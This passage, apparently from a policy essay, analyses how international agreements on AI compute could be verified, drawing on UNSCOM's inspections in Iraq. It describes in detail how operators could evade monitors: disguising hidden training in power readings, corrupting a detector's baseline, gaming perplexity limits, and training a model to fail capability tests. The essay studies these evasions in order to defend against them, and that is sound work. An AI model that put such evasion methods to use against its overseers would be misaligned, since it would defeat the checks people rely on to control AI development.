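Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as placing the problem "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". His account is self-serving, but it probably also describes how the chips leak. A manufacturer knows its first buyer but may know nothing about who owns the chips after two or three resales, so a registry would help only if every later owner had to report too.

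The senators were most interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips. Nvidia tried to check the shipments, but Megaspeed blocked some checks. According to AP, Huang told the senators that Megaspeed did not seem to want Nvidia to inspect every box. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but says it has found no proof that the company smuggled chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

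The episode shows how little a seller can do once it has delivered the goods. Nvidia could only refuse the next order, whereas UNSCOM could open any box in Iraq and had an embargo to back its requests. Huang also said that data centres often leave new computers in their boxes for weeks or months, so inspectors would need the right to open the boxes and could not treat chips as suspicious just because they were unused.

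Paperwork has failed in other cases. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that US prosecutors have brought four cases since 2025 that involve shell companies and false documents. Official checks on buyers can also fail. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department approved a sale of Nvidia chips to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared to be vacant. The import mechanism for Iraq addressed this risk by sending inspectors to the declared customer, and a chip registry would need a similar check.

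Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* put the number at up to 1.5 million. On the rough assumption that servers cost $40,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion Malaysian gap would amount to about 80,000 chips. The two figures are compatible because the smaller one covers only one route over two years. Even 80,000 chips would be eight times the number in the example above.

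Chinese companies use some chips in other countries remotely. Grunewald thinks that these and smuggled chips probably make up almost half of China's computing power. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Chips used this way would pass every location check, because they are where the registry lists them. An agreement that limits a country's AI developers, and not just the data centres on its territory, would also need records of who rents the chips.

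### Old stock and home-made chips

A registry that recorded only new sales would miss the AI chips that companies had already bought. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that millions of these chips already existed and that they knew of no central record of them. Old sales records, declarations and inspections could bring many of them into the registry, but the initial count would be uncertain. UNSCOM had the same difficulty in Iraq, where it drew up its monitoring baseline before it knew what Iraq had done at Al Dawrah.

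Time would help somewhat, since old chips wear out and make up a smaller share of total capacity as faster ones arrive. But they could still carry out a training run above a fixed threshold, and better algorithms would get more out of that run.

Domestic production is a more lasting problem. By 2003 Iraq was learning to make its own growth media, which would have left inspectors without a foreign seller to ask. China is much further along with chips. According to Mills, Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of China's market for AI server processors in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 per cent from about 95 per cent in 2022. Shares of computing power may be quite different, because chips vary in speed. But for roughly two-fifths of that market, the manufacturer and the customer both answer to the Chinese government, so the government could make their records agree.

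China would have a similar complaint about the United States. Nvidia and many of its biggest customers are American, so a Chinese inspector would also find both sets of records under one government's authority. The best outside evidence would come from the factories in Taiwan that make most of Nvidia's chips, but Beijing might not consider them neutral. UNSCOM did not have this problem because it was inspecting one country and the sellers were in others. Two chip-making powers would probably each want inspectors or cameras in the other's factories, a measure Scher and Thiergart also recommend.

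Ansari warns that the opportunity may not last. The most ambitious hardware mechanisms take up to four years to develop and about four more to spread, and by then many more factories may be making advanced chips. That is a reason to start with a simple registry and physical counts, which need no new hardware.

### An excess that would not stand out

Comparing Iraq's growth-media imports with its declared need worked largely because the imports were so much larger. Inspectors could tell that Iraq's account was false without knowing where each drum was.

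AI has no such ceiling. A cloud company that buys 10,000 more chips than last year can say that it expects more customers, and often that will be true. If the forecast proves wrong, the company will have an honest explanation for its idle chips. Inspectors could compare its purchases with its revenue, electricity bills and building plans, and they would have good reason to visit a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips and hardly any customers. But they could not distinguish a diversion of 1 per cent from normal variation in the business.

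Chip inspectors can therefore borrow UNSCOM's use of records that the suspected party does not control, but they need a different test. They would have to check whether each chip is where its owner says it is, whereas UNSCOM could ask whether Iraq had any use for so much growth media. Checking each chip is closer to how UNSCOM tagged fermenters than to how it exposed Al Hakam, and it requires far more work.

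### Searching for undeclared data centres

If chips go missing, inspectors could look for the buildings that house them. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment might raise the total to between 10 and 15 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low because it leaves out some company sites and Chinese facilities. Inspectors could plausibly check a list of that length.

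Smaller sites are harder to identify by their electricity use. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and hospitals, hotels and refrigerated warehouses of that size use electricity in much the same steady way. Developers can increasingly split a training run across several sites, so a violator might not need a large building.

Satellites can detect large data centres, their power lines and their waste heat. Scher and Thiergart think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would not make it the main part of a verification system because smaller collections are too easy to hide among ordinary computers. Electricity records could reveal a site that looks like a warehouse from above if the local power company cooperates, but a company in the suspected country may have to refuse. Ansari found no published study of how often power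 monitoring would raise false alarms, so it is unknown how many buildings inspectors would visit needlessly.

In Iraq, invoices and insiders guided inspectors much better than governments' tips about suspicious buildings, which were nearly useless. A hidden data centre also needs transformers, cooling equipment and network cables, and the companies that sell them keep records. It needs builders and engineers, who could inform inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite pictures as a supplement, and whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as the methods that states could use soonest. The paper leaves open how well these would work, since that depends on how many people know about the hidden work and how loyal they are. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments had no defector who could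 tell them which institutes to visit until 1989.

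## Checking what a declared data centre is computing

Inspectors who count chips can learn where the chips are but not what they compute. A declared data centre could switch from permitted inference to forbidden training with no visible change, much as the vaccine plant at Al Dawrah switched to botulinum toxin. But inspectors have a better chance of detecting the switch in a data centre, because they can have a computation logged in detail and then repeat parts of it.

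### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims that inspectors would have to check:

- the declared work is what the chips really did;
- that work complies with the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
- nobody has a large undeclared collection of chips.

A cheating state would exploit whichever claim inspectors check least well, so a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest check. Inspectors would look for undeclared chips by tracking sales and searching for the buildings that house them, and would judge compliance largely by testing models. At a declared data centre, they would also have to establish that the declaration of what it computes is true and complete.

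The same paper describes six largely independent layers of evidence.

| Layer | What inspectors would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip ran | Flaws or back doors in the chips |
| Network taps | Records of data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements, to compare with re-run samples of the declared work | Imprecision |
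| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacking | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But Baker and colleagues warn that developers may need fewer people as AI automates engineering.

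### Repeating samples of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes the best-known way to check a declared training run. The developer saves snapshots of the weights during training and keeps a transcript of the data and settings it used. Inspectors load one snapshot, repeat the steps that supposedly followed, and see whether they arrive at the next snapshot. They do this on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world so that the developer's secrets cannot leak.

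*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientific training runs, uses hashes and a random draw to stop a dishonest developer from learning in advance which segments inspectors will repeat. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. The developer first publishes a hash that covers a batch of snapshots. A random draw then determines the segments, using a number generated after the hash was published. The developer can no longer replace an invented segment, because the replacement would not match the hash.

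As with sampling chips, inspectors need surprisingly few checks. If 1 per cent of a run's segments are false, the probability that 300 random checks find at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

The number of checks needed barely depends on the length of the run. For a run of 100,000 segments, 300 checks would repeat only 0.3 per cent of the computation. A low overhead matters politically, as Shavit points out, because developers would accept 1 per cent much more readily than 20 per cent.

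The formula was misleading for visits to Al Dawrah because every team shared the same blind spot. Checking randomly drawn segments avoids that problem only if inspectors can recognise a false segment when they rerun it. If they recognise half of the false ones, they need about 600 checks instead of 300. If a developer can fake segments that always pass, more checks will not help. Baker and colleagues consider such fakes a real possibility and recommend additional tests to catch them.

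An inspector who reruns a computation may not get exactly the same result, even if the operator is honest. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can slightly change the total. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same computation can therefore give different results on different chips, or even on the same chip with a different schedule. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could exploit that tolerance to smuggle out information or disguise altered software.

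For inference, researchers have largely removed this tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports software that predicts the exact outputs of four types of Nvidia chip by modelling every rounding decision. The operator must report details such as how many requests the chip processed together, and the check is then pass or fail. *DiFR* (2025) instead replays inference with the operator's random numbers, which exposed even subtle departures from the declared set-up. It did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

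For training, *SciCheck* still accepts small rounding differences. Emulating the chips in software might remove these differences, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that emulation takes around 10,000 times as much computation as the original. At that rate, repeating 0.3 per cent of a training run would take 30 times as much computation as the whole run, so inspectors would need real chips of the same type.

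### Computation that nobody declared

The 95 per cent in the example applies only to segments the developer declared. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Its owner declares an honest training run on 9,000 of them, says the other 1,000 are idle, and secretly trains a second model on those. In a year, at 40 per cent of peak, the hidden run could reach

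1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations

This is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Inspectors could repeat every declared segment and find nothing wrong, because they would be testing only what the host had prepared. The same thing happened at Al Hakam, where inspectors were falsely reassured by samples from equipment that Iraq had already scrubbed.

To find the second run, inspectors need to account for everything the chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a secure processor alongside each AI chip, which would attach a "receipt" to every result stating how much computation had gone into it. An inspector could add up the computation behind a finished model by following the receipts back to the random numbers from which training began. Receipts could also contain hashes of the training data.

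In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one version of such a processor within two years and fit it to existing chips. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that tamper-resistant monitoring software for chips still did not exist in 2026. Without it, an operator who controls a chip can make the chip falsely report that it is idle.

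### Keeping evidence for later

A finished computation leaves no residue like the anthrax spores in Iraq's soil, so someone has to record evidence while the computation is running and decide how long to keep it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world and hash everything that passes. The operator would store the data, and inspectors would receive only the hashes, which reveal nothing useful about the contents. If inspectors became suspicious two years later, they could demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility analyse it. The operator could not substitute an innocent version, because its hash would be different.

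UNMOVIC kept part of each sample in reserve for a similar reason. In this design, though, the host keeps the evidence and could claim to have lost it, as Iraq claimed to have burned its records. An agreement would need a rule for missing data, for example that inspectors treat the corresponding computation as undeclared.

The design avoids any processor that both sides must trust. Optical splitters divide the light in a cable, so each side can read the same signal and do its own calculations. An operator could hide information in the timing of messages or in spare fields in their headers, so the device changes the timing and overwrites those fields. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration model.

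The device would make it hard to send the results of hidden work out through the network, but an operator could still train a model and carry it out on a disk, so the design relies on someone also watching the building. Taps between the chips could reveal more. However, engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre to tap every link, and the operator would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys.

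### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow links could carry text to and from customers but would be far too slow for the corrections that chips exchange during training. This needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

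A limit on the speed of links between groups of chips can leave enough capacity to serve customers while making training very slow. To train a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, chips have to exchange a correction for each weight after every step, which comes to 200 gigabytes at two bytes per correction. Suppose a group of chips serves 10,000 customers, each of whom receives 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Cankaya and colleagues note that the usual packaging adds about 200 bytes to each token. The group therefore needs a link of about 100 megabytes a second. At that speed one exchange of corrections takes 33 minutes, and a training run of 100,000 steps would need more than six years for the exchanges alone.

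But the groups could train separately and combine their corrections only once every 100 steps, which would cut the exchanges to 23 days. Inspectors could then make operators add the packaging outside the slow link. The link would carry about four bytes a token, so it could be fifty times slower, and the same exchanges would take more than three years. Operators might find ways to compress the corrections, so any fixed limit would need regular revision as training methods improve.

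### Recognising training by its power use

An inspector outside the chip can still measure how much power it uses. During inference, data pass through the network once. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates corrections to the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then an update to the weights. When thousands of chips train together, they also alternate between computing and exchanging corrections, typically about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls with each cycle.

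In 2026, researchers tested several ways to recognise these patterns. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single chip, so the method did not rely on the chip's own readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter for a whole data centre.

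| Test | Main result | Hardest disguises | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, nine chip types | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 43–87% detected | An operator could falsify the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Few disguises tested |
| Kimpson, one chip | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | All 188 hidden episodes found | Needs an honest recording of permitted work |
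| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated data centre | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, 1% false alarms | At least 87% detected within a day | No measurements from a real data centre |

These figures are encouraging, and in one respect they are better evidence than the trial visits for the BWC protocol. No host of those visits is known to have hidden a mock weapons project, whereas here the researchers played the violator. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and improved the detector. In the last round the violator knew how the detector worked, and some disguises escaped up to 94 per cent of the time. After the detector was retrained on other disguises of this type, it caught 43 to 87 per cent of those it had not seen. But the same small team designed both the disguises and the detector, and a state would have far more people and no reason to publish its methods.

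False alarms may be a bigger practical problem than the table suggests. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate 10,000 separately monitored chips would raise about 27,000 alarms a day. Because a large training run needs thousands of chips, inspectors could reasonably ignore isolated alarms and wait for many chips to raise one together, though nobody has yet tested this on a real data centre.

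Even a perfect detector of training would not be enough to verify an agreement that allows some training runs and forbids others, because power use reveals little about which model a developer is training or on what data. Baker and colleagues therefore treat this kind of classification as a supplement to their six layers. The meter in the simulation also responds to any load with a similar rhythm, including some unrelated to AI.

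### An honest baseline

Kimpson's method depends on inspectors recording permitted work while the operator controls the chip. Kimpson tested what happens if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording. The alarm threshold came from 340 five-second windows of permitted work, about 28 minutes in total. Mixing in 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, reduced detection of the best-hidden training run to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

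As with UNSCOM's faulty baseline in Iraq, more monitoring does not help, because every later comparison repeats the original mistake.

Resident inspectors could prevent much of this by supervising the recording and making sure that the chips do nothing else during it. They would have to repeat it on several days, because a monitor that relied on a short recording from one day flagged 29 per cent of permitted work on other days. They should also occasionally run their own training to check that the monitor detects it. These tests have to resemble what a violator would do, because Kimpson's corrupted monitor still flagged over 99 per cent of ordinary training while missing all of the hidden run.

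### Methods that fail for different reasons

UNMOVIC's advice to combine several kinds of evidence also applies to AI. Power meters, for example, are not enough on their own, because the energy a chip needs for an operation depends on its settings and on the format of the numbers. An operator can declare work at a setting that uses more energy, run it at one that uses less, and use the saved energy for hidden computation.

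Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much work an operator could hide in this way. With a power meter alone, inspectors could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If inspectors can also repeat the declared work at the settings they observed, and the operator accepts several other restrictions, the amount they cannot rule out falls to 5.9 per cent.

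This is a large improvement, but for the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, 5.9 per cent still comes to about 1.9 × 10^25 operations a year. That is an upper limit, and a real operator might manage much less. Inspectors could not rely on this combination to enforce a threshold of 10^25 operations, though it might be good enough for a threshold of 10^26.

Adding methods helps less if they share a weakness. All four tests in the table rely at least partly on power readings, so a disguise that smooths out power use could weaken them all. That disguise would not affect network records or an engineer's willingness to talk. But an operator with a second, secret cable might evade the network records without changing the power readings. Resident inspectors who know the building have a better chance of finding the cable.

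### Training that no company would choose

At Al Hakam, inspectors wrongly assumed that nobody would grow dangerous microbes without good containment. A similar assumption in AI is that serious training needs one enormous site. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases several proposals on frontier training's reliance on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure". Belfield expected that a leading data centre in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. If so, governments could concentrate on five to ten very large companies.

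That reasonably describes how companies behave when nobody forbids them to train, since they put chips together for efficiency. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers learned to train well across many sites. Scher and Thiergart expect violators of a ban to spread training in this way, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. By 2025 Baker and colleagues were describing the "growing success" of training spread over many smaller clusters.

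The less learning a developer loses when its sites exchange corrections less often, the smaller those sites can be. If the loss is modest, ten sites of 1,000 chips could replace one of 10,000. Each would draw only 1 to 1.5 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit every data centre in the world above a certain size, but these sites would fall well below it. An agreement should therefore count all the chips that one owner controls, wherever they are. Tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers would still work against training spread across small sites, but searching for large buildings would not.

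The same mistake can affect judgements about cost. Rahman and Tajdari argue that diluting training with other work, or padding it with idle time, makes no economic sense at frontier scale. Companies would probably agree, but a government that badly wants a forbidden model might accept a wasteful training run, just as Iraq built a bomb that would have spread its biological agents poorly.

In the data-centre simulation, the most successful disguise randomly varied the amount of work in each training step. In a small test model, training disguised this way needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. At that rate, a 90-day run on the same chips would take about 174 days, which is a substantial delay but one a state could accept.

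The disguise also worked better than the detection rate of 87 per cent suggests. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 such runs and found that their test would never catch about 25 of them, however long the monitoring lasted. Most of the runs that were hard to detect had a rhythm between roughly 0.9 and 1.3 steps a second. The simulation chose the rhythm at random, but an operator who knew the test could deliberately choose one in that range. Still, whistleblowers and other inspectors have twice as long to notice a run that takes twice as long.

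### Whose hardware to trust

For verification, AI's greatest advantage over biology is that inspectors can repeat a computation, whereas a vaccine maker cannot repeat last year's fermentation and get exactly the same batch. To repeat the computation, inspectors need hardware they can trust. In the arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and guard the chips in this trusted cluster, while the host controls the room around it and limits what information leaves. This protects the integrity of the inspectors' check and the confidentiality of the host's information.

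This is harder if the two sides use different chips. American inspectors might not have a copy of a Chinese chip that they trust, and Chinese inspectors might suspect a back door in an American one. The host could convert its code to run on the inspectors' hardware, but the results would then match only approximately, and the inspectors would again have to decide how much difference to allow.

Relying on security features inside the chips requires even more trust. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Many hardware flaws are impossible to repair after manufacture, so the chips may have to be replaced. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

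Separate sensors and network taps look more promising for existing data centres. Both sides can agree on a simple design, watch the factory make the devices and take apart a random sample. But precise monitoring might need a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One device per rack would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide work.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* drafts a treaty that combines permanent on-site monitoring with repeated samples and slower links. If inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This would be costly for the owner, but inspectors could check it with an ordinary power meter, without relying on the chips.

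## Verifying limits on models and research

Inspectors can enforce a limit on computation by counting chips and checking workloads. But governments worry about what models can do, and the amount of computation behind a model is becoming a less reliable measure of that. An agreement could instead limit models' abilities or restrict the research that improves them. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, argued publicly about how to measure such a limit.

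### Why compute is an imperfect proxy

Governments based their rules on compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Belfield accepted that rules based on a model's abilities would be more direct, but pointed out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, when it may be too late to prevent harm or theft. Belfield also assumed that computing power would keep driving progress, and conceded that significant improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for rules based on compute.

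Such improvements have since occurred. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. In 2024, Belfield had expected governments to raise the threshold over time so that it would cover only a few models.

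In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. Nesov considered a case in which one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods have since made training three times as efficient. Both numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how a fixed limit weakens as training methods improve. The 10,000 chips that could go missing from a registry of one million would need almost two and a half years to perform 3 × 10^26 operations. With the newer methods, they could match that model in under ten months, and another threefold improvement would cut the time to just over three months. Regulators can lower the threshold, but then inspectors have to account for more of the chips.

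Post-training also adds ability. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI abilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the spread of reinforcement learning and of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Reinforcement learning uses compute too, so a threshold can include it. But a violator that already has a good model could skip pre-training and would need compute only for post-training.

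A developer can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute for inference, which a limit on training would not restrict. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5 per cent of its attempts, and a computer can check the answers. With the same weights, the chance of at least one correct answer is 40 per cent after 10 attempts and over 99 per cent after 100.

### The perplexity proposal

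Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that comes closer to ability than compute does. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The model reads text it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then

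log-perplexity = average of −log p over all tokens

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity (also called pre-training loss) of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing at random between two tokens. Lower values of both are better.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gave log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI said a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and it expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to cross common limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

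On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as one measure. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

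Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and praised the measure as a research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The measure doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, developers can game it, and such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

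Kaplan used OpenAI's own models to show how much a model's loss can leave out. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

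A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet likewise rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". An arms control limit needs an upper bound, because inspectors want to be sure that a model that passes is not dangerous.

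A perplexity limit would still be of some use. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved sharply since. A limit would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, but it would have restricted the company this year. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated from models with downloadable weights that abilities at a fixed perplexity still grew about half as fast as at the frontier. If that also holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less, since developers would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

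### How a developer could fail on purpose

Companies usually want high scores, so evaluators look for signs that a developer has inflated them. A company near a perplexity limit would instead want a worse score, and doing badly on a test is much easier than doing well.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

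A less obvious trick would also work. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.76, and its developer makes it give a probability of one in a million to one correct token in every hundred, where it would otherwise have given one half. Its average rises by

0.01 × (13.8 − 0.7) ≈ 0.13

The model now scores 0.89, close to GPT-4's score, though it has lost almost nothing of value. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thought that a developer would lose almost nothing through such evasion.

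Larsen and his co-authors would have auditors read the training code and data to look for these tricks. The auditors could also train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer had suppressed. But some choices would be hard to judge. A developer might change its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, or train the model to predict several tokens at once. Either change could affect the score and still have a sound engineering reason. The auditor would then have to judge the developer's intent, even though the limit itself is a number.

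*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, even without cheating, the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, a model that always gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.51 is always right, and its log-perplexity is 0.67. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.2 the tenth time. It is wrong once in ten, but its log-perplexity is only 0.17 because it gives the right answer such a high probability the other nine times.

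Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, as a first standard that developers could improve. That seems reasonable for companies that want to slow down but fear doing so alone. Rival governments would have more trouble, because they would have to let each other's auditors read their most valuable code, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

Kaplan proposed tracking a model's abilities after all training, whether it can evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would verify the figures. Tracking all three would cover more of what matters than a single number and be harder to game. It would also require more judgement, and there is still no agreed way to measure AI's contribution to research.

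### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can request access through the provider's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code. A company that wants European customers has good reason to cooperate. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when a state would most want to know about a rival's model.

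An evaluation over an ordinary interface also leaves open which model is answering. A company could send the inspectors' questions to a weaker version. Scher and Thiergart suggest a stronger method that uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. A check could work as follows:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights.
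2. The protected chips load the weights, confirm that they match the hash and run the inspectors' tests. The inspectors never see the weights, and the developer never sees the tests.
3. The chips that serve users confirm that they have loaded weights with the same hash.
4. Inspectors take a random sample of real answers and repeat the computation with the tested weights, as in other workload checks.

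This would expose a company that tested one model and ran another on the same chips, but it would not reveal a second model on undeclared chips. A capable state might also break the chips' security.

Ordinary updates would also complicate verification, because any change to the weights produces a different hash, whether the developer has fixed a trivial fault or trained the model to attack computer networks. Inspectors would have to repeat the tests after each update or agree on which updates are harmless. A model with the same weights can also do more if it has better tools or more compute at inference, so the tests would have to allow at least as much inference compute as a determined user could afford.

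Even an authentic test can miss an ability. Designing a working cyberattack proves that a model can do it, but if the model fails, inspectors may have prompted it poorly or its developer may have trained it to fail. A negative result can therefore mislead inspectors, as negative samples did at Al Hakam. Extra training to bring out hidden abilities would make a negative result more convincing, though inspectors could never be certain that they had tried hard enough.

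Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility that an AI system both sides trust could do the testing. It could examine a model's secrets and report only whether the model complied. But two rivals would first have to agree that neither had tampered with the AI inspector.

### Restricting research

The draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in 2025 would go further by limiting training and also banning research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as work on better methods for training across scattered hardware. To check compliance, inspectors could interview people who used to do such research, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. UNSCOM's experts had wanted to track Iraq's weapons scientists in much the same way, but Iraq refused.

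MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research, while the BWC lets biologists study dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes. The draft has a stronger reason to include research, since better algorithms would steadily weaken its compute limits. But limits on research are harder to verify than almost anything else in the treaty.

Inspectors could at least find out which experiments a company ran. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of every job its chips run. Each entry would record who ran the job, on what type of chip, for how many hours, and with which model and data. Auditors would check the entries, and the company would publish what share of its compute went to making models more capable. In their example, an agreement cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent.

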